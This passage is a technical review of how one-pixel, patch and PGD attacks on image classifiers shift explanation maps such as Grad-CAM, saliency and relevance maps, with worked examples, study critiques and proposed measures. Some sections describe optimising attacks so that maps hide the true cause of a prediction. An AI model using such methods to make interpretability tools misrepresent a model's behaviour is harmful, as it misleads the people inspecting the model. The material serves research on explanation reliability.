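### How one pixel changes gradients elsewhere

The weights in the small network are fixed, so its maps can change only where the features change. In deeper networks, the gradients also change, sometimes far from the altered pixel.

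The explanation map moves because ReLU makes each unit either on or off for a given image. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explain in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the network is a linear function of the pixels, with a constant gradient, as long as no unit switches. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps.

Take a unit that looks at two distant pixels, $p$ and $q$, and adds its output directly to a class score:

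$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p + q - 1.5)$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the sum is −0.6 and the unit is off. Small changes to either pixel have no effect, so both have a saliency of zero. If an attack raises $p$ to 0.9, the sum becomes 0.8 and the unit turns on. The saliency of $p$ is now 2 and that of $q$ is 1, so $q$ appears on the map even though the attack did not change its colour.

Both pixels must lie in the unit's receptive field. In a first layer with 3 × 3 filters, they can be at most two steps apart in each direction, but after several pooling layers, one pixel can change the gradient anywhere in the image. With max pooling, the pixel can also make a different position the largest in its block, which moves the block's whole gradient there.

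This effect also occurs with Grad-CAM in networks such as VGG-16, which have several layers after the last feature maps. If a unit in those layers switches on or off, the weight of an entire feature map can change. If the weight doubles, every active cell in that feature map counts twice as much, including cells whose features the pixel did not change. Like the small network, a typical ResNet has only average pooling and one linear layer after the last feature maps, so its Grad-CAM weights for those feature maps stay fixed if the explanation map uses scores.

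Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give a general approximation for a small change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

Here $S$ is the class score and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. If only the value at position $j$ changes, by $\delta_j$, the gradient at position $i$ changes by about $H_{ij}\delta_j$, which is zero unless the two positions interact. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient map never changes.

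The approximation misses the jumps in a ReLU network because $H$ is zero wherever no unit switches. Ghorbani and colleagues worked around this by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, while they designed their attacks. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses softplus during training to make the gradient change gradually. The approximation also requires $\delta$ to be small, but a one-pixel attack typically moves a colour across half its range.

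The prediction can flip without any unit switching state. Suppose the adversarial class's lead over the true class is $3p - 1$. Raising the pixel value $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 takes the lead from −0.4 to 0.5, but the gradient of the lead is 3 in both images. Each class's gradient map stays the same, and so does the difference between them. The map for the predicted class changes only because the predicted class does. A contrastive gradient map would therefore miss this attack, since a gradient measures sensitivity and not how far the pixel moved. Multiplying the gradient by the change in the pixel gives 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is the full change in the lead.

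Integrated gradients includes that multiplication. With the clean image as the baseline, it would assign the entire change in score to the attacked pixel, because no other pixel changed. That attribution is correct, but it holds for every network and every one-pixel change, so it doesn't show how the pixel changed the score.

Gradients for a fixed class can also change a great deal without a flip in the prediction. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every value in 512 ImageNet images up or down by 8 (presumably out of 255), fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed the same on average, while the labels did not change. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) searched for small changes that made an image's map resemble the map of an unrelated image while keeping the output almost constant. Both studies altered whole images,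 so neither shows how often changing one pixel is enough.

Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the change that most affects the map and the change that most affects the score for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that the two can be at right angles. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. It still suggests that a search for the pixel that most affects the prediction won't necessarily find the one that most affects the map.

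### The size of a Grad-CAM cell

According to *F-CAM* (2021), networks such as ResNet50 shrink the image by a factor of up to 32 before the last feature maps. A 224 × 224 image then gives a Grad-CAM map of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR-10 image, so the map cannot single out one pixel within the block.

Software smooths the grid when it stretches it over the image, which makes the map look more precise than it is. An isolated bright cell appears as a soft spot centred on its block, but the attacked pixel could be anywhere in that block, including a corner about 22 pixels from the centre. A CIFAR-10 network whose last feature maps have 8 × 8 cells has smaller blocks, with 16 pixels per cell, although each cell still covers 1/64 of the image.

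The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a cell's receptive field is usually much larger than the block drawn for it, so the attacked pixel may lie outside the block.

Grad-CAM can also highlight places that have no influence on the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image and found that Grad-CAM still gave that part positive scores. This can happen because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the gradient averaged over all its cells. If the gradient is 0.8 at three cells and zero at the fourth, the weight is 0.6 everywhere. A pixel that activates the feature in the fourth cell then adds a bright patch to the map without changing the class score. LayerCAM, a variant that Eshghi and colleagues describe, uses the positive gradient at each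 position separately and would leave the fourth cell dark.

Several methods produce finer maps. *F-CAM* trains a decoder to enlarge them, and *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the features from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before it makes the map, which improved two common quality measures on 2,000 ImageNet images. But the added detail has to be inferred because the coarse grid lacks it, and Eshghi and colleagues warn that high resolution can amplify noise. Neither quality measure tests whether the map can locate a single altered pixel.

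### When to expect no visible shift

The predicted-class map should stay in place when both classes depend on the same region and the changed pixel affects that region too. If the small network's cat evidence (4) and dog evidence (3) were both at the top left, raising the dog evidence to 5 would flip the label without moving the bright spot. This is plausible for similar classes, such as two bird species, because much of the evidence for both lies on the same object.

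Some methods give nearly the same map for any class. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), the layer-wise relevance maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each show both animals. With such a method, the class change is close to zero, so any clear shift after an attack must be a fixed-class change.

An attack that only adds evidence for another class, as in cases A and B, doesn't change the map of the true class, however high the network's confidence in the wrong label. If the attack instead weakens all the evidence for the true class by the same proportion, the map matches the original after rescaling.

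A Grad-CAM map may also be too coarse to show a shift. If the evidence moves by 10 pixels within a 32-pixel cell, the bright spot does not move.

Whether the map shifts can even depend on a one-line choice in the code between class scores and probabilities. If a pixel flips the label between albatross and fulmar, the score-based map for the predicted class would barely move, because both classes' maps highlight the bird. The probability-based maps of two dominant classes are almost complementary, as Eriksson and colleagues confirmed, so the same flip would swap most of the bright and dark areas.

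## Before-and-after comparisons of explanation maps

Several research groups have compared a trained network's explanation maps before and after an attack. In their example images, attacks on one or a few pixels often leave a bright patch on the map at the changed pixels. Attacks that change every pixel give mixed results. Almost all of this evidence is a handful of pictures, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have measured how far maps move after one-pixel attacks.

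### The conflicting-saliency hypothesis

Some of this work builds on a hypothesis that Vargas and Su proposed at the end of their paper on propagation maps, which trace a changed pixel's effect through the network. They saw a similarity to saliency maps, which rank pixels by their influence, and suggested that an attack disturbs the saliency map enough to change the predicted class. On this view, the attack diverts the network from the evidence for the true class. They did not test the hypothesis.

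"Attention" here is a metaphor for the bright region of an explanation map. Software computes the map from the network's features and gradients in a separate calculation that the prediction doesn't use, so a disturbed map can't cause a wrong label. The changed pixel alters the features, which changes both the label and the map.

The hypothesis is still testable if it means that successful attacks weaken the evidence for the true class. In that case, the true-class map should fade or move. If an attack instead only adds evidence for the adversarial class, the true-class map should stay the same. The predicted-class map can move in either case, so distinguishing the two requires fixed-class maps.

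### A few-pixel attack and PGD on the same network

Kotyan and Vargas tested the hypothesis in 2021 on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with PGD and with the pixel attack of Su and colleagues, using a public software library for both. For the clean and attacked images, they used guided backpropagation to make saliency maps and the last convolutional layer to make Grad-CAM maps. They made each kind of map for the predicted class, the true class and the adversarial class.

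| Map | Few-pixel attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, predicted class | Shifts to the changed pixels | Spreads out |
| Saliency, true class | Hardly changes | Spreads out |
| Saliency, adversarial class | Changes clearly | Spreads out |
| Grad-CAM, predicted class | Moves towards the changed pixels or away from them | Stays in the same region |
| Grad-CAM, true class | Hardly changes | Changes strongly |
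| Grad-CAM, adversarial class | Changes most | Moves close to the true class's original region |

Kotyan and Vargas do not say how many pixels the attack changed. They write of "few pixels" and include a limit in their formulas, but give no value for it. Their results may therefore come from attacks on several pixels, and citations of them as evidence about one-pixel attacks should mention this.

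The evidence is also entirely visual. The workshop version of the paper shows three images for the pixel attack and two for PGD in each comparison. Kotyan and Vargas do not explain how they chose these images or count how often each pattern occurred. With so few examples, coincidence is a real possibility. If the bright region covers 20 percent of an image, a pixel at a random position has a 20 percent chance of lying inside it. Across three images, the chance that this happens at least once is

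$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

The finding that maps moved either towards the changed pixels or away from them is also hard to contradict, because almost any visible change would fit one of the two descriptions.

Kotyan and Vargas conclude that their results support the conflicting-saliency hypothesis, in which an attack draws the network away from the evidence for the true class. But in the fixed-class maps, the pixel attack barely changed the map for the true class. It mainly changed the map for the adversarial class, which suggests that it added evidence for the wrong class instead. PGD fits the hypothesis better, because it strongly changed the Grad-CAM map of the true class.

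In some images, the Grad-CAM map of one class shifted away from the changed pixel while the map of another class concentrated on it. Kotyan and Vargas take this as a sign that the network has learned complementary features. A simpler explanation is that they calculated their maps from probabilities, which makes the Grad-CAM maps of two dominant classes nearly opposite.

This also makes the stable true-class maps harder to interpret. If the maps of the two classes are opposites, a large change in one should come with a large change in the other. But a picture that mainly shows the bright areas could hide dark areas becoming darker. The images are therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

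Kotyan and Vargas claim in their abstract that PGD makes intermediate layers lose attention for the correct class, but they computed Grad-CAM maps only from the last convolutional layer and left the other layers to future work. Their formula for the Grad-CAM map of an attacked image also uses the true class, which is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text indicates that it should use the adversarial class.

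### One changed pixel in photographs of cats and dogs

Klawikowska, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski (2020), in *Explainable AI for Inspecting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used an attack that changes exactly one pixel. They trained a VGG-16 network to tell cats from dogs on 8,000 photographs of 112 × 112 pixels and tested it on another 2,000. They then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the pixels.

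In the main example, FGSM and the one-pixel attack each made the classifier label a photograph of a cat as a "dog". After FGSM, the colours of the heat map were almost reversed, so that the most relevant areas became the least relevant and vice versa. After the one-pixel attack, the map was centred on the changed pixel.

Klawikowska and colleagues then retrained the network on its original images plus successfully attacked ones, separately for each attack. The network trained on one-pixel attacks again labelled the attacked photograph "cat", and its map looked much like the one from before the attack, with no bright spot at the pixel. This shows that an oddly coloured pixel does not always produce a bright spot. However, retraining changed both the network's weights and the class that the map explained, from "dog" to "cat", and either change could have removed the spot. A "dog" map from the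 retrained network would help to separate these causes. If it still highlighted the pixel, the change of class would be at least part of the reason the spot disappeared.

The reversed colours after FGSM could also have a partly technical cause. A network that chooses between two classes often has a single output, with high values meaning "dog" and low values meaning "cat". Klawikowska and colleagues used a training loss that suits this design but do not say how many outputs their network had. If the output goes from −2 to 2 and a pixel keeps its 10 percent share of the output, its relevance goes from −0.2 to 0.2. If every pixel keeps its share, the whole map reverses. But the one-pixel attack also turned "cat" into "dog", and its map did not simply reverse, so a change of sign can't explain the difference between the two attacks.

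The paper says that the effects were similar across the whole set of images, but the table it cites for this contains only accuracies. The network was 85.80 percent accurate on the clean test images, 58.37 percent after the addition of images attacked with FGSM, and 64.62 percent after the addition of images with one changed pixel. These figures mostly reflect how many attacked images the researchers added. The clean test set had 2,000 images, of which the network classified 1,716 correctly, and the FGSM test set had 940 more. If the network got all 940 wrong, its accuracy would be

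$$\frac{1716}{2940} = 58.37\%$$

which is exactly the reported value. The same calculation for the 660 added one-pixel images gives 64.51 percent, within about three images of the reported value. The researchers seem to have added only images on which the attack had worked, so the table can't show how often attacks succeed, and it contains no information about the maps.

Klawikowska and colleagues also looked for patterns across many images. They used relevance propagation at the network's last layer to compute a list of numbers, called a signature, for each image. They then used UMAP, which plots complex data as points on a plane, to place images with similar signatures close together. The groups of cat and dog images partly overlapped, and most of the images whose classification FGSM had flipped lay in or near the overlap. This suggests that images with features of both classes are the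 easiest to attack, but it does not show where the explanation map shifts within an image. The researchers say they also applied the method to one-pixel attacks, but their plots cover only FGSM. They describe all these results as preliminary and qualitative.

### A study that found almost no change

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, measured how attacks affect explanation maps and found almost no effect. They tested EfficientNetV2B0, a convolutional network, on 189 ImageNet photographs, using FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and is closely related to PGD. The attacks changed many predicted labels, reducing accuracy from 89.94 percent to 58.73 percent with FGSM and to 45.50 percent with BIM.

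The researchers tested Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of an image. For each photograph, they outlined the object with a segmentation program and kept the 15 percent of pixels that the explanation method rated highest. They then measured how well the two areas matched by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

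| Overlap with the object (IoU) | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 19.83% | 34.66% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 19.63% | 33.67% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 19.46% | 32.75% | 24.63% |

The largest drop was 1.91 percentage points, for Grad-CAM after BIM. A second measure, the root mean square error (RMSE) between the map and the outline, changed just as little. Nur and Sadat conclude that these two measures, combined with these explanation methods, are poor at revealing an attack.

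Comparing each map with the object, instead of comparing the clean map with the attacked one, can miss a shift in the explanation. Suppose the object covers 300 pixels. The clean map highlights only the 150 pixels in the object's left half, and the attacked map highlights only the 150 in its right half. Both maps have an intersection over union (IoU) of 50 percent with the object, so the measured change is zero even though the maps share no highlighted pixels.

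RMSE can also give a blank map a good score when the object is small. If the object covers 13 percent of the image and its outline has the value 1 inside and 0 outside, a blank map has an error of $\sqrt{0.13} \approx 36$ percent. That is about as good as SmoothGrad's 36.21 percent on the clean images, the best result in the study. SmoothGrad also had the lowest overlap with the object, so the best method depends on which measure is used.

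The averages include images whose label did not change, but this explains only a small part of the result. The accuracies correspond to 170 correct labels on the clean images and 86 after BIM, a loss of 84. If the whole drop in Grad-CAM's overlap came from 84 images, it would be

$$1.91 \times \frac{189}{84} \approx 4.3$$

percentage points for each of them, which is still small.

The choice of attack probably matters more. FGSM and BIM change the whole image slightly, so a map has no single spot to move to. The small change in Grad-CAM maps also agrees with Kotyan and Vargas's PGD results, in which the predicted-class map stayed in the same region. Swaps between similar classes could also have kept the change small, because the maps for such classes often cover the same object.

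Nur and Sadat's results therefore do not contradict the reports of bright spots at changed pixels, because their measures could have missed a large shift and their attacks may not have caused one. Their code and images are public, so other researchers could answer part of the question by directly comparing the clean and attacked maps for only the images whose label changed.

Their result differs from the reversed heat map after FGSM in the photograph of the cat. That map came from another explanation method and a network with only two classes, so several differences could be responsible. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that an earlier study found a consistent shift of the Grad-CAM region in all the models that study tested, but does not give the size of the shift.

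### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers still rely on example images. *STROKE* (2026) presents an attack that covers about 2 percent of an image's pixels, or roughly 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. It compares Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet50 and reports that they "often shift" away from the object. The attacked image's map explains the adversarial prediction, so part of the shift may come from the change in predicted class.

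*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) has a better design in one respect, because it uses Grad-CAM to explain the attacker's target class whether or not the attack succeeded. After a failed attack, the map shows which regions support the target class, even though their evidence is too weak for the classifier to predict it. The paper does not measure how much the maps shift, and it warns that Grad-CAM only illustrates where evidence lies and does not establish what caused the prediction.

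Morshed and colleagues list ten studies of one-pixel attacks that use visual measures, such as feature maps and pictures of pixel changes. They describe these measures as qualitative and hard to compare. They conclude that research on one-pixel attacks makes too little use of interpretability methods, and they leave visualizing attention shifts in transformers to future work.

### How to measure a shift

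A useful measure compares the clean map $M$ directly with the attacked map $M'$. No single measure describes every kind of shift, so a study should report several measures.

**Overlap of the top regions.** Let $T$ and $T'$ be the cells with the highest values in each map, for example the top 15 percent. Their overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

The overlap is 1 if the same cells are brightest in both maps and 0 if the two sets share no cells. Two random sets, each containing 15 percent of the cells, would have an overlap of about 0.08, so a result near that value means the attack has replaced almost the whole bright region. The measure does not show how far the region moved, since a shift to neighboring cells counts the same as a shift across the image.

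**Distance between centres.** The centre of a map is the average position of its cells, weighted by their brightness:

$$c(M) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}$$

The distance between the centres $c(M)$ and $c(M')$ shows how far the map as a whole has moved. This measure requires maps without negative values, and it can miss a change of shape. For example, if one bright spot in the middle splits into two equal spots on opposite sides, the centre stays where it was.

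**Rank correlation.** This measure ranks all $n$ cells by brightness in each map and compares the ranks. If $r_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $k$ and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k r_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation does not depend on how the software scales the colours, but it can stay high when a different cell becomes the most important. If the darkest cell in an 8 × 8 map becomes the brightest and the others keep their order, that cell moves by 63 ranks and each of the other 63 cells moves by one. The squared rank differences then sum to $63^2 + 63 = 4032$, and the correlation is 0.91 even if the new peak is across the image from the old one.

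**Distance from the peak to the changed pixel.** If $q$ is the position of the changed pixel and $\mathrm{peak}(M)$ is the brightest point of a map, the movement towards the pixel is

$$\Delta = \|\mathrm{peak}(M) - q\| - \|\mathrm{peak}(M') - q\|$$

A positive value means that the peak moved closer to the pixel. If the peak was 14 pixels away before the attack and 3 pixels away afterwards, $\Delta$ is 11. With an 8 × 8 Grad-CAM grid on a CIFAR-10 image, a peak at the centre of the correct cell can still be almost 3 pixels from the changed pixel, so distances smaller than that mean little.

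The distance on the clean image matters because the map may already be bright at the pixel before the attack. Morshed and colleagues cite a study of 800 CIFAR-10 images in which attacks on high-saliency areas succeeded 79.3 percent of the time. If the changed pixel is in such an area, a bright spot there after the attack is not evidence that the map has moved.

A study should also report the maps' total brightness before rescaling, because none of these four measures changes when a map fades evenly.

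### The controls a comparison needs

The most important control is to measure fixed-class maps for both the true and the adversarial class, and the difference between the two. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) point out in *DiffGradCAM* that someone can train a network to produce misleading maps of single class scores without affecting its decisions, which is another reason to measure the difference.

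Comparing maps before and after failed attacks tests whether a map moves only when the label changes. This control is needed because Vargas and Su found that successful and failed attacks had very similar effects inside the network. If the adversarial-class map moves as far after failed attacks as after successful ones, the shift is a reaction to the changed pixel and doesn't explain the wrong label. For a failed targeted attack, the class to explain is the attacker's target. A failed untargeted attack has no adversarial class, but the wrong class with the highest score on the attacked image can be used instead.

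Successful attacks are better compared with changes to other pixels in the same photograph than with failed attacks on other photographs, which may be easier to classify. Applying the successful colour change to a random pixel shows how an unusual colour alters the map at a place where it rarely affects the classification. The random pixels should be about as far from the centre as the attacked ones, since successful attacks cluster near the centre.

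Neighbouring pixels would make an even closer comparison. Vargas and Su moved the successful attacks on their ResNet to an adjacent pixel, keeping the same colour change. About 510 still changed the label and about 1,130 did not. Comparing the maps of these two groups would show whether the shift depends on the label or only on the pixel. Under the conflicting-saliency hypothesis, the true-class map should weaken more when the label changes than when it does not.

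The distance from a map's peak to the attacked pixel needs its own control. Two random points in a 32 × 32 image are about 17 pixels apart on average, but objects and successful attacks both tend to be near the centre, so the peak and the attacked pixel will often be close by chance. A simple control is to pair each map with the attacked pixel from another image. If the distances are just as short in these mismatched pairs, the maps are not responding to the attack.

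SmoothGrad and LIME use random samples, so two runs on the same clean image can give different maps. A study that uses them has to measure this variation first and count only larger shifts as effects of the attack.

Such a study could be small. It would need about 385 successful attacks to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of maps that move towards the changed pixel. At the 33 percent success rate that Vargas and Su found for ResNet, it would have to attack about 1,200 images.

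## Controlled tests of whether explanation maps are faithful

An explanation map can move because the explanation method is unreliable or because the network's behaviour has changed. Comparing the two maps can't separate these causes, so researchers have designed experiments in which they know part of the right answer beforehand. Some researchers change the prediction by altering one small region and check whether the map highlights that region. Others keep the prediction the same and try to move the map.

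### From a moved map to an unfaithful one

The argument against a moved map has three premises:

1. The clean image and the attacked image look almost the same to a person.
2. Their explanation maps highlight different regions.
3. A faithful method gives similar maps for images that look almost the same.

A one-pixel attack often changes the explanation map even though the two images look nearly the same to a person. If the network also treated the images alike, the change in the map would show that the explanation method is unfaithful. But the attack changed the network's output, so the network does not treat them alike, and a faithful map may have to change too. Faithfulness does not depend on how similar the images look to a person.

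With integrated gradients, the map has to change whenever the class score does, because the pixel scores add up to the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's. If the "cat" score is 0 for the baseline and a one-pixel attack lowers the photograph's score from 6 to 4, the pixel scores must add up to 6 before the attack and 4 after it, so an identical map would be wrong. This does not justify every shift, because the sum does not determine which pixels' scores change.

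A more defensible third premise would require similar maps only when the images look alike and the network gives them nearly the same output. One-pixel attacks can't test this version because they change the output.

### From a moved map to a faithful one

A bright patch at the attacked pixel does not prove that the explanation method has found the cause of the misclassification, because a program that never runs the network could produce the same patch. Suppose the program scores each pixel by how much its colour differs from the average of its eight neighbours. A red pixel in a blue sky then gets the highest score in the image, so the map shifts there after the attack. It would shift there even if the attack failed or the red pixel had no effect on the score of any class.

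Grad-CAM does use the network, but as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, it can still highlight regions that have no influence on the prediction.

### What supports a class and what caused the flip

People use explanation maps to find out which regions of an attacked image support the adversarial class and which change to the image flipped the label. The two answers can differ even if the map is perfect.

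Suppose a clean image scores 5.0 for "cat" and 4.8 for "dog", and changing one pixel adds 0.3 to the "dog" score. The pixel caused the flip, because without it "cat" would still win, but it supplies only 0.3 of the final "dog" score of 5.1, or about 6 percent. A correct map of the cause would therefore put all its weight on the pixel, while a correct map of the support for "dog" would put only about 6 percent there. In case C of the small network above, the pixel adds nothing to the winning score, so a correct map of support gives it no weight.

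Most explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, measure how much each region of an image supports a class. A map that does not highlight the attacked pixel is a poor guide to why the prediction changed, but it may still faithfully show which regions support the class.

One-pixel attacks are useful for testing explanation maps because the cause of the label change is known. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the network relied on, so there is nothing to compare the map with. After a one-pixel attack, the original and altered images differ at a single pixel, and restoring that pixel's original colour restores the original label, regardless of how the network works internally.

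### A patch that Grad-CAM does not highlight

In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash tested Grad-CAM on errors whose cause was known. They pasted an adversarial patch of 64 × 64 pixels into a corner of each 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, where it covered 8.2 percent of the area and mostly avoided the main object. For each photograph, they picked one of the 999 wrong classes at random and adjusted the patch's colours until the network predicted that class. Nothing outside the patch changed, so the patch must have caused the error.

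They compared an ordinary patch with one designed to stay dark on the map. For the second kind, they minimised

$$\ell(\tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch, $t$ is the target class (not the true class here), and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the network predicts $t$. $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM map for the target class, scaled to add up to one. The sum is the share of the map's brightness that falls on the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much that share counts. A completely even map would have 8.2 percent of its brightness there.

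| Network | Brightness on ordinary patch | Brightness on hidden patch | Success of ordinary patch | Success of hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.90% | 3.2% | 94.34% | 94.70% |

The VGG-19 results come from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and those for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 from 5,000. GAIN, a network trained with object outlines to give better Grad-CAM maps, was tested on a different image collection, and its maps were no harder to fool.

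Failed attacks can't explain the low figure for VGG-19. The hidden patch failed to produce the target class in about 22 percent of the photographs. Even if the map had been completely dark at the patch in all of those photographs, the average for the successful attacks would be only $6.80 / 0.7788 \approx 8.7$ percent.

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not necessarily show the true cause of a prediction. Their results support this, but it is harder to tell whether Grad-CAM also misrepresents the evidence for the class. A photograph of a bulldog usually contains little evidence for a randomly chosen class such as "soccer ball", so the patch can't merely have reversed a small difference in scores, as the pixel did in the example with scores of 5.0 and 4.8. It had to add a lot of evidence for the target class or lower the scores of competing classes.

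The hidden patch may add this evidence outside its own area. ResNet-34's final layers are simple, so a Grad-CAM map made from its last feature maps shows how much each cell adds to the class score, except that it drops negative values. If the researchers used those feature maps, most of the positive evidence for the target class was in cells outside the patch. The patch could have put it there, because the receptive fields of those cells can include the patch. The map would then be accurate about the cells, and the mistake would be to read it as if each cell depended only on the pixels below it.

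The researchers also made occlusion maps for GAIN. The ordinary patch received 80.44 percent of the brightness and the hidden patch 31.59 percent. The researchers say the hidden patch is concealed from occlusion too, but its share of the brightness is nearly four times its share of the area, so occlusion still highlighted the cause, though less strongly.

Grad-CAM sometimes missed a patch that nobody had tried to hide. Subramanya and colleagues trained one ordinary patch for each of 20 classes to work on many photographs. The "bus" patch succeeded on 92.6 percent of the test photographs but contained 0.0 percent of the map's brightness, and the "potted plant" patch succeeded on 98.7 percent but contained 1.1 percent. For most of the other classes, the patch contained more than 75 percent of the brightness. The bus and potted plant results matter more for one-pixel attacks than the hidden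 patches do, because a typical one-pixel attack does not target the map either.

When the attack covers the whole image, there is no known location to check the map against. On 5,000 photographs, the Grad-CAM map for the original class kept an average of 77 percent of its brightness in place after a PGD attack, and 64 percent when the attack also targeted the map. Subramanya and colleagues point out that such shifts do not necessarily mean the explanation method is wrong.

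### The same test with one pixel

Subramanya and colleagues cite the one-pixel attack as earlier work, but their patches contain 4,096 pixels. Neither Kotyan and Vargas nor Klawikowska and colleagues searched for a pixel that changes the predicted label but stays dark on the explanation map.

Differential evolution could run such a search with a small change to its score. Instead of maximising the probability of the adversarial class alone, it would maximise

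$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') - \lambda\, \hat{G}^{a}_{q}(x')$$

where $\hat{G}^{a}_{q}$ is the brightness of the adversarial-class map at the changed pixel $q$. Hiding the cause would probably be harder than with a patch, because the attacker chooses five numbers instead of 12,288 colour values.

The results would also be harder to interpret. One-pixel attacks aimed at a chosen class rarely succeed, so most successful attacks probably lead to a class whose score was already close to the original class's. The pixel may then contribute only a small part of the new class's score, and a map of the support for that class could correctly show little at the pixel. A fairer test would use the difference between the two classes' maps, as in the small network, and measure how much of the change in that difference lies at the pixel.

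Researchers could also test explanation maps without the optimisation. Zhao and colleagues found an average of 37 vulnerable pixels in each vulnerable CIFAR-10 photograph with ResNet18. Making a map for each of these attacks would show how often the changed pixel is marked as unimportant by chance.

### Attacks that move the map and keep the label

The opposite experiment keeps the prediction and changes the map. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2017. If $M(x)$ is the map for the predicted class and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between two maps, they looked for a change $\delta$ that solves

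$$\text{maximise } \mathcal{D}\big(M(x), M(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged prediction}$$

Three kinds of attack were tested on explanation maps. The first lowered the scores of the most important pixels, the second moved the centre of the map, and the third drew the map towards a chosen region. One attack, using 300 steps and changes of at most 8 per colour value, moved the bright region of a "trailer truck" map onto a cloud above the truck. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the first two kinds of attack changed the maps far more than random changes did, while leaving the predicted labels the same and barely changing the confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest to fool of the three main explanation methods.

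Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that each one's explanation map resembled the map of an unrelated photograph. They minimised the distance to the target map plus a penalty for changing the network's output. They set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel, but the altered photographs stayed very similar to the originals. The attack worked on six explanation methods, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The network's predicted labels all stayed the same, and the median change in its output was about 0.001.

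Both attacks use the network's gradients. AttaXAI, an attack by Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, uses only the network's outputs and explanation maps, with up to 50,000 queries per image. They ran it on 100 pairs of images for each setting and report that all labels stayed the same and the maps closely matched their targets.

The numerical results of Tamam and colleagues are less clear than their pictures. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the final map and the target map averaged $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, which corresponds to a typical error of $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ per pixel. If the maps add up to one, as in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, that is 1.4 times the average pixel value in a 224 × 224 map, which is $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$. Tamam and colleagues do not give the error before the attack in their summary of results, so it is hard to judge how far the maps moved.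 Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the map error fell by about a third, but the difference between the original and the altered image tripled.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one step. It finds the class the network ranks second for a photograph, takes another image that the network confidently assigns to that class, and blends the second image's most important colour values into the photograph. The budget is the share of values blended and the weight of the second image. The table shows the results for 10 percent of the values and a weight of 3 percent. The explanation method is DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by comparing the photograph with a set of reference images.

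| Network | Map change, attack | Map change, random noise | Confidence change, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 points |
| ViT-B16 (vision transformer) | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 points |

The map change is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the sum of the original map's values. These figures don't measure how far the highlighted areas move, because doubling every value would count as a 100 percent change even though the highlighted areas stayed in place.

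On ResNet-18, random noise changed the map almost as much as the attack did. When the attack altered only 1 or 5 percent of the values, noise changed the map more than the attack did. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms noise, but the results clearly support this only for the transformer. The ResNet-18 result is stronger evidence of the maps' instability than of the attack's effectiveness.

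In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that compares an image with written labels. Their attack, X-Shift, alters the image so that different patches match a chosen text, such as "ground", while the predicted label stays the same. CLIP makes its prediction from one summary vector for the whole image, but the explanation map uses a separate vector for each patch. An attacker can therefore change the patch vectors while keeping the summary vector nearly the same.

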